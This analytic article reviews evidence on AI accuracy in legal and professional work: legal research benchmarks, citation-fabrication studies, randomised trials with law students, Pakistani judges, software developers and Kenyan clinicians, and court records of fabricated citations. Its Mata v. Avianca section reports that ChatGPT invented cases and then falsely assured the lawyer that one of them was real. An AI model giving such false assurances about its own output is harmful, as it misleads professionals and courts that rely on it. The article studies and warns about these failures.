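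Thomson Reuters also said that its own testing found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. That is compatible with 42% accuracy on a deliberately difficult set of questions. Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. They were testing whether RAG had solved the problem, as some marketing implied, and far fewer failures would have shown that it hadn't. They also complained that no vendor had published evidence outsiders could check. Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asks ten questions a week would get about one inaccurate answer among them.

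All these figures describe products from early 2024. They are a poor guide to what Lexis and Westlaw sell at the end of 2026.

### A test in which AI products outscored lawyers

Unlike the study by Magesh and colleagues, *VLAIR* included a human baseline. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published it in October 2025. Six large law firms, among others, helped write 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered them over two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. In July 2025 Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

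Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%, and every product beat the lawyers on all three criteria. This is strong evidence that AI can do well even when its sources are checked, because the graders had the reference sources in front of them and citations counted for much of the score.

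ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products, but they scored six points higher on average for their sources.

Graders gave each answer from 0 to 3 points for accuracy, so a score of 80% means an average of 2.4 points, not that 80% of the answers were right. An answer earned 0 if it was substantively wrong or missing, and 2 if it reached the right conclusion with minor problems. A tool could average 2.4 by earning 3 points on four-fifths of the questions and 0 on the rest, or by earning 3 on two-fifths and 2 on the rest. A tool with the first pattern would need checking every time, while one with the second might be safe for many purposes.

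The lawyers received fewer zeros overall than the AI products, even though their average score was lower. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers wrote short answers that were correct but left out some elements of the reference answer. Some of the AI products' zeros, however, were for missing answers, which are unlikely to mislead anyone. Because of technical problems, Counsel Stack didn't answer four questions and Midpage didn't answer three. The published results don't separate these cases from wrong answers, so they can't show whether the tools gave dangerous answers more often than the lawyers did.

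The overall scores, which put the AI products between 5 and 9 points ahead of the lawyers, are safer to rely on than the margins Vals AI reports for individual questions. According to Vals AI, the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers' margin when they did better averaged 9. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, so the margins must use some other comparison, perhaps with the best AI answer to each question.

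### What the Vals result leaves out

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears among the products. Vals AI had invited the most widely used legal research vendors. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study chose not to take part in this one. Participants could also withdraw their results before publication. Vendors with bad scores have a good reason to withdraw them, so the published scores may be better than those of legal AI products in general. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was a customer. None of this is a reason to doubt the scores of the four products that stayed in.

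The tools received each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up and none of the products' special workflows. This probably held them back, since a lawyer would normally refine a disappointing answer. The lawyers couldn't ask for clarification either. But the prompts told both the tools and the lawyers where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law", and in practice working out which law applies is often part of the job.

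Two of the published examples show that lawyers and AI products can do badly on different questions. One was about remedies under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as terms from securities law and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question. The other question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profits. The AI products scored at least 80%, while the lawyers scored 18% because they hadn't explained the exceptions.

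Vals AI dropped one question after discovering that it named the wrong jurisdiction. The mistake had accidentally tested how the tools handle a false premise. Three of the four AI products, as well as the lawyers, identified it and answered under the correct law.

All participants except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, with scores about 14 points lower on average. Fourteen questions are too few to measure this weakness well, but a larger test has examined it directly.

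### Fifty-state surveys and a flawed answer key

Lawyers often need to know which states have a particular law. The US Department of Labor publishes a survey of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of federal attorneys more than six months to prepare. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) turned this survey into 1,647 yes-or-no questions and used them to test the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for surveying state laws. They also tested STARA, Stanford's statute-search system described earlier, which several of them had helped build.

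Westlaw's tool was right on 58% of the questions, Lexis+ AI on 64% and STARA on 83%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. These two commercial tools did no better than an older general-purpose RAG system, which scored 66%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut from its questions the explanations they gave the other tools. This may have lowered its accuracy, but its customers face the same limit.

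Afane and colleagues also asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty. On a sample of 24 answers, 12 changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who tried the tool on three states could have overestimated the reliability of its fifty-state survey.

When the researchers reviewed STARA's 181 apparent false positives, they found that STARA was right in 135 of them and the federal attorneys had missed the law. This correction raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The 135 omissions also mean that the attorneys' survey, which had served as the answer key, was wrong on at least 8% of the questions, so STARA was roughly as accurate as the attorneys. Both may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because a law that both missed would still count as a correct "no" for each.

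The 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers didn't fully correct those. On the three questions they did check, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right, so a full correction would probably have raised Westlaw's score by just a few points.

This test doesn't show how the legal products compare with the leading general models of 2026. The closest evidence is Ho and Martin's single question about ten states, on which Claude Fable 5 did better than Westlaw's tool.

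### Whether newer models still invent cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) examined whether fabricated citations are disappearing as models improve. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 of the citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

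The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. By the earlier calculation, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher, though clustering would probably reduce both. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and many of those cases took longer to check because they were more obscure than the landmark cases GPT-3.5 tended to cite.

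This is good evidence that a newer model isn't automatically safer, but it covers only free models up to late 2025. The researchers also based their requests on documents that had already got people into trouble in court, so other legal work might produce fewer fabrications.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, found better results for the best models. Even when they answered from memory, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no references to statutes. Several small models that anyone can download did much worse, including Qwen3-8B, which invented about 19% of the sections it cited. Statutes are fewer and more widely quoted than court decisions, so the best models may still invent cases. The results suggest that the rate of invention depends heavily on the model, and people without lawyers are the most likely to rely on a free one.

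### Using AI to check citations

Liu and colleagues also built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal passages for testing whether AI can catch bad citations. Most of the passages came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. They invented cases, swapped names, changed page numbers, altered quotations and misstated what real cases held.

GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the items it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, caught 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. Most of the models found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to catch, and GPT-5 found only 53% of them. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model alone wouldn't solve that problem.

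About a quarter of the citations in the full set contained an error, far more than in most real filings. If one citation in a hundred were bad and Claude raised false alarms at the same rate as in this test, it would produce roughly ten false alarms for every error it caught. Using it may still be worthwhile, since checking only the flagged citations takes much less time than checking all of them. The larger concern is that it would miss a third or more of the errors, and a lawyer who treated unflagged citations as verified would not catch them.

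The automated checks also found more than ten citation mistakes that the human authors of the original briefs had made.

### Current models on complete answers

Two tests from late 2026 grade current systems more strictly, passing an answer only if it includes everything required. Neither covers the research assistants that Westlaw and Lexis now sell, so there is still little independent evidence about those products.

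*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 413 questions that practising lawyers wrote at Vals AI's request. For each question, the lawyers listed what a correct answer must contain, averaging about nine requirements. Models could search the web and a free database of court decisions. To pass, an answer had to meet every requirement and have accurate citations.

The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 43% of the questions but earned 85% of the available points with partial credit. Some gap was inevitable because passing a question meant meeting all of its many requirements. If a model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine requirements, it would pass about 23% of questions. Claude passed more because its omissions were concentrated in fewer answers.

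Many of the omissions mattered, though not all of them would hurt a client. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every requirement but failed on their sources. All 13 models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, which fits the weakness on multi-state questions in the earlier Vals study.

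One published question is about a haulage company that has stopped paying rent on defective refrigerated trailers. Claude's answer cited eight authorities, all genuine, but missed one required point. Kimi K2.6's answer covered every required point but cited no authorities. A lawyer who checked only the citations or only completeness would have passed an answer that failed the other check.

An AI judge graded the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority verdict of three attorneys 87% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. Drozdov and colleagues did not give lawyers the test, so nobody knows what a good lawyer would score. The score would probably be well below 100%, because a competent lawyer can easily leave out one of nine points that a colleague considers essential.

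Scores have risen since. The live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, covers 208 of the questions. By November 5, 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 56% of them, and three others were one question behind. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed only 39%, slightly fewer than the older GPT-5.5, so a firm can't assume an upgrade will improve its legal research.

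The other test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, uses documents as well as questions. It has 120 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as reviewing a set of contracts before an acquisition and writing a report for the deal team. A panel of three AI models grades the work and gives it a score of zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

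| System | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark met more of the requirements than Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal product, but produced about fifty times as many material hallucinations. A partner who compared their reports for coverage might well have chosen Muse Spark. This is the clearest evidence so far that one current legal AI tool can have higher average quality than another and still make serious errors more often.

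Astra for Law's rate amounts to about four material hallucinations in 120 tasks, which is very good. But the check compares the work with the documents supplied for the task, so it is a weaker test of claims about law outside those documents. With so few hallucinations, the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured one.

The low pass rates also need careful interpretation, because a report that misses one requirement out of many may still save a lawyer hours. Scores are also low in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a separate run of Harvey's benchmark, where the best model passed 27% of tasks.

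### Better than a lawyer and still in need of checking

Suppose lawyers give seriously wrong answers to 12 in 100 research questions, and an AI tool does so for 7. The tool is clearly better, but if a firm sent out 1,000 of the tool's answers unchecked, 70 would be seriously wrong, compared with 120 of the lawyers' answers. Many firms already have a senior lawyer review an associate's research because 120 would be too many, and 70 may be too many as well. The comparison helps a firm decide whether a lawyer or the tool should write the first draft. Whether anyone needs to check the draft depends on how many errors remain and how much harm they would do.

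The example also suggests a cheaper way to check answers. A firm could have both the lawyer and the tool answer its most important questions, then look closely wherever they disagreed. If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on fewer than 1 question in 100, and only one would be wrong on about 17 in 100. This would work well on questions like those about the unlicensed broker and the Federal Trade Commission, but less well on multi-state surveys, which are hard for both. The firm would also have to pay for two answers.

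In an earlier experiment, federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 the same case. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This result is a reason to doubt that human judgment is a safe standard for AI to meet.

Still, the cases were all versions of one dispute, so a perfect record on them is good evidence that GPT-5 applies that sort of rule consistently, but weaker evidence about its accuracy in other areas of law. The answer key also counts every departure from the law as an error. Some judges may have departed from the law on purpose because they thought the result was unfair, and people disagree about whether judges should do that.

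### Judgment, real files and the user

These tests can include only questions whose answers experts agree on. Drozdov and colleagues therefore left out strategy, negotiation, advice to clients and drafting choices with several good solutions. AI may be better or worse at that work than at research. The contracts professors preferred AI answers to policy questions, which suggests that AI can do well on some questions without a single right answer, but the AI answers were only about 90 words long.

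Test questions are also tidier than real legal work. They usually include the facts needed to answer them, and often the date and jurisdiction. A client's file may be missing a page and contain two versions of the same contract and an email that contradicts both. Harvey's tasks are closer to real work because the model has to find the relevant clauses in a set of documents, but somebody has still chosen the documents and written the instructions.

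Most importantly, these tests measure the tool without its user. A lawyer asking a real question doesn't have the graders' reference answer, and Drozdov and colleagues warn that fluent, well-organised answers can seem authoritative even when the central conclusion is wrong. But a lawyer may also notice a gap in a weak answer and get a better one by asking again. A lawyer who read *Robers* would soon have seen that Westlaw's tool had the ruling backwards, but one who only checked that the case existed might have cited it to a judge.

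## Randomised trials of professionals working with AI

How well a professional does with an AI tool depends on the tool's accuracy and on what she does when they disagree. Suppose a lawyer answers 80% of research questions correctly, a tool answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, both will be right on 72, only the tool on 18, only the lawyer on 8 and neither on 2. If she could always tell which answer was right when they disagreed, she would score 98. If she always deferred to the tool, she would score 90, and if she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would score 85. If she always kept her own answer, she would score 80 and lose the time she spent reading the tool's answers.

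Comparing lawyers who use AI with lawyers who don't would not show which of these happens, because the users may have been faster or more careful to begin with, or may save the tool for easy matters. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who works with the tool, or which tasks a person does with it, so other differences tend to even out. They can then estimate the tool's effect and how much of that estimate could be luck.

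### Law students with two kinds of tool

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz then joined a larger team to test newer tools on 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. The team released its results in 2025 and published them in 2026 in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that plans its answer before giving it) and two with Vincent (a legal research tool from vLex that uses RAG). The team randomly assigned tasks to conditions. Because every student worked under all three conditions, differences in ability largely cancelled out.

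The tasks resembled the work of a first- or second-year associate. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, they included a client email, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement and a letter about a clause restricting competition. The students were trained to use the tools beforehand, and the graders marked the work blind.

The students did considerably better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that both tools improved clarity, organisation and professionalism. The o1-preview model also improved the legal analysis on three tasks, while Vincent had a mixed effect on accuracy. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional task. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

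The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes totals of 3 in the assignments done with Vincent, 4 in those done without AI and 11 in those done with o1-preview. If every student finished, there were 254 assignments under each condition. The totals for Vincent and for no AI are too close to show any difference. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time if the true rates were equal, so the trial suggests that o1-preview added hallucinations but doesn't establish it.

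These totals reflect the students as well as the tools, because a student who caught an invented case could remove it before handing in the work. The totals are therefore more useful to a law firm than a hallucination rate for the tool alone. They also show that people working without AI sometimes misstate their sources. The tool that improved legal analysis the most also had the highest total.

Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided only free access to their tools. The participants were students, who may have had more room to improve than experienced lawyers, and the tools date from 2024. Still, the trial is good evidence that AI can improve the quality of beginners' legal work as well as their speed.

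The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a later randomised trial in which students who used AI early in their work did better afterwards, even without it. Using AI to revise finished analysis carried more risk.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

A much larger trial involved working judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary. It is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from about 129,000 judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups:

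- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in using it for judicial work;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. It included warnings about hallucinated citations and gave judges practice in checking answers against sources. The design lets researchers separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of learning to use it.

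Mehmood and colleagues found that judges given targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those given the general course. After 40 weeks, they had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for the general-course group. The targeted training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

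Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the spring of 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year than with no trained judges, equal to 6.3% of the average district's total.

This result is less certain than the one about usage because it doesn't come from comparing the three groups. The court statistics cover whole districts and end in December 2024, while the judges on the general course, with or without JudgeGPT, started only in 2025. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who had received early targeted training. The order in which volunteers were trained was random, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't, and a district with many keen judges might have been speeding up anyway.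 The researchers also compared each district with its own past and found little sign of different trends before 2024, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The effect is also surprisingly large. If 20% of judges produced a 6.3% rise in a district's output, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, assuming they started with average caseloads and their colleagues didn't speed up too. Yet they logged in only about one and a half times a week. JudgeGPT may have helped with the tasks that held up the most cases, but an effect this large needs to be confirmed with records of individual judges.

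### What appeals and text scores can miss

Resolving more cases would be of doubtful benefit if the decisions got worse. Mehmood and colleagues found no rise in the appeal rate, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure, the estimated rate fell by less than 1%. If litigants had appealed the additional cases at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would have risen by about 6%, and the estimates are precise enough to make a rise of that size unlikely. This is good evidence that the courts weren't rushing decisions that litigants could see were bad.

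Appeals are a poor measure of less visible errors. Fewer than 2 in 100 cases led to an appeal, and a losing party may not notice that a judgment misstates a precedent, or may lack the money to challenge it. A judgment that cites an invented case can reach the right result, in which case nobody has much reason to appeal. If JudgeGPT mainly helped judges close simple cases, the appeal rate could fall even if their decisions in difficult cases got worse. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but there may not be enough of them to study for several years.

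The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It picked the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. When two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons, their pooled verdicts matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

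This is weak evidence of better judgments. The opinions came from only 259 judges, who submitted them through the course, and on one of the statistical tests the difference could be due to chance. The trained judges' later opinions also contained more AI-written text, which a language model might rate higher because it resembles its own. Above all, the criteria did not include whether the cited authorities existed or supported the judgment, so an opinion with a fabricated citation could still score well.

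### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known test of users' own impressions of AI is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 experienced software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

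The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers themselves logged how long each task took, and these measured times contradicted their overall impression. This kind of misjudgment is easy to make because a developer does each task only once. If a task takes two hours with AI, he has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

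The evidence that AI slowed the developers down is weaker than the evidence that they overestimated its help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that AI made developers 19% slower or added 24% to their hours, depending on how one averages the tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, but another reasonable method for such a small group gave an interval that just included zero, so AI may have made almost no difference to their speed. Neither interval comes close to a 20% saving, so it is very unlikely that AI helped as much as they thought.

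Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had high standards. Earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%.

METR began a second study in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had returned from the first study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They estimate a 4% cut for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

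The researchers think these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty, because he might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Lower pay may also have put some people off.

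METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first study is therefore a poor guide to the value of today's coding tools, but it is still good evidence that experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has run several tests of an AI tool called AI Consult in live care. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, which used an OpenAI model to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician asked.

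Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found nothing harmful in the 99 with enough documentation to assess. By the arithmetic given earlier for trials without failures, that should rule out a rate of harmful outputs above about 3%. But a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 cases from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

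The difference is too large to be plausibly due to luck. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful by the audit team's standards, 99 cases would include no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 audits. The panel may have noticed more problems or counted milder ones. It rated only 2.5% of outputs as major safety concerns, and at that rate 99 cases would include none about 8% of the time. The panel also looked only at the tool's most comprehensive type of response, which has more room for mistakes.

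Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases where it appeared. The panel also had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' original notes, and the tool helped reduce a risk in 118 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the tool's advice.

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of its AI tool that ran automatically. It showed a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician filled in the record, and the clinician had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Independent physicians who read the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for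 every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment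 mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's.

The trial therefore didn't establish whether the tool helped patients recover. The estimates ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Reviewers did find better records in the AI group. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were about 70% higher, and the gain for treatment plans was similar.

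The effect may have been small partly because clinicians did not act on much of the tool's good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts. It rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. For this tool, getting clinicians to act on sound advice may matter as much as making the advice more accurate.

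### When users' impressions are right

Penda's clinicians seem to have been right that AI Consult improved the parts of their work they could see. When an alert points out a missing test or an unnecessary antibiotic, the clinician can consider it and correct the record at once. Independent reviewers found the same kinds of improvement. But clinicians could not see how each patient would have fared without the tool, and the trial found no clear benefit to patient outcomes.

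An individual success doesn't settle that question, even if it is real. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a Penda clinician who credits the tool with helping her detect a baby's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The trial's estimates are consistent with cases like this, and a 14-day follow-up might miss much of the benefit of finding a heart defect early. But Njeri would remember this case vividly, whereas if she followed bad advice from the tool and the patient got worse at home, she probably wouldn't know.

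Enthusiasm for a tool is also a poor predictor of how much people use it. In the Pakistan trial, judges with JudgeGPT became more supportive of AI in their work by about the same amount whether they had taken the targeted or general course, even though one group used the tool several times as much as the other. Judges without JudgeGPT already averaged 3.5 on a four-point scale of support, so the survey may have had too little room to show a difference between the groups.

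Estimates of time saved deserve particular caution. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier findings on the gap between perceived and actual gains. The upward trend is plausible because the tools have improved a great deal, but the survey can't show whether the true figure is 2 or much smaller.

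A professional can also judge correctly how much time AI saves her and still misjudge how much it benefits her firm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI made coding more productive, but with AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so less of the gain reached the finished product. The study was not randomised and concerned software. The same thing could happen in a law firm if associates drafted faster but partners spent longer checking the drafts.

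A firm can test fairly cheaply whether AI saves its lawyers as much time as they think. Before each suitable task, a lawyer tosses a coin to decide whether to use AI, then records all the time spent on the task, including verification and any later corrections by colleagues. She has to accept the result of the toss even when she would much rather use AI, or the test will have the same problem as METR's second study. The test also requires many tasks. With 246 tasks, METR could estimate only that the slowdown was between 2% and 39%, so one lawyer with twenty memos would detect only a very large effect.

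Most trials, even well-randomised ones, are too small to detect rare harms. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial at Penda would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

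## Court records of fabricated citations

A trial large enough to measure rare errors is expensive, but courts receive a vast number of filings and sometimes record what went wrong. When someone notices that a brief cites a nonexistent case, the judge may write an order explaining what happened, occasionally with sworn statements from the lawyers. These orders are good evidence of what professionals' own checks miss, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counts the sound briefs that lawyers write with AI.

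### What the lawyers checked in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), the federal judge, Castel, described how Mata's lawyers had answered that argument. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took to be "like a super search engine". When he asked it for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline for suing, it produced fabricated ones.

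Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca did do some checking:

- Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase.
- He looked for the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. His testimony left it unclear whether he did this before filing the brief or only afterwards.
- LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. He read it for flow and grammar but opened none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.
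- Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was.

Only the searches were verification, and one of them had exposed the problem. Schwartz explained it away by supposing that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". The two successful searches should not have reassured him much either, because by the formula given earlier for short trials, two clean results are compatible with a fabrication rate as high as 78%.

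When the court demanded copies of the decisions, LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The supposed decision begins with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline had denied him boarding, so a careful reader should have been suspicious without looking anything up. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find them, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

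### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting decisions like this one in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A copy of his database from late January listed 912, so the total grew to about two and a half times that size in ten months.

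Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Most entries concern fabricated citations, while others concern real cases that a brief misquoted or misdescribed, or that a higher court had overturned.

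Many of the decisions in Charlotin's list did not impose a penalty. Of the 50 most recent in late January, 21 ended in a warning, sometimes with a further order.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The number of entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

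A separate British list shows a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

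The lawyers' entries matter most for judging how well professionals catch errors. There are enough of them to show that serious AI errors have repeatedly got past trained people and into court.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed in the United States since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and the comparison makes the risk look tiny.

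But most of those 40 million cases probably contained no legal argument written with AI. If 1% of them did, the figure becomes one in about 420. If courts also identified only one bad filing in ten, it becomes one in 42. Both assumptions are invented, and the true values could be much higher or lower. The court record therefore can't show whether lawyers using AI file fabricated citations almost never or alarmingly often.

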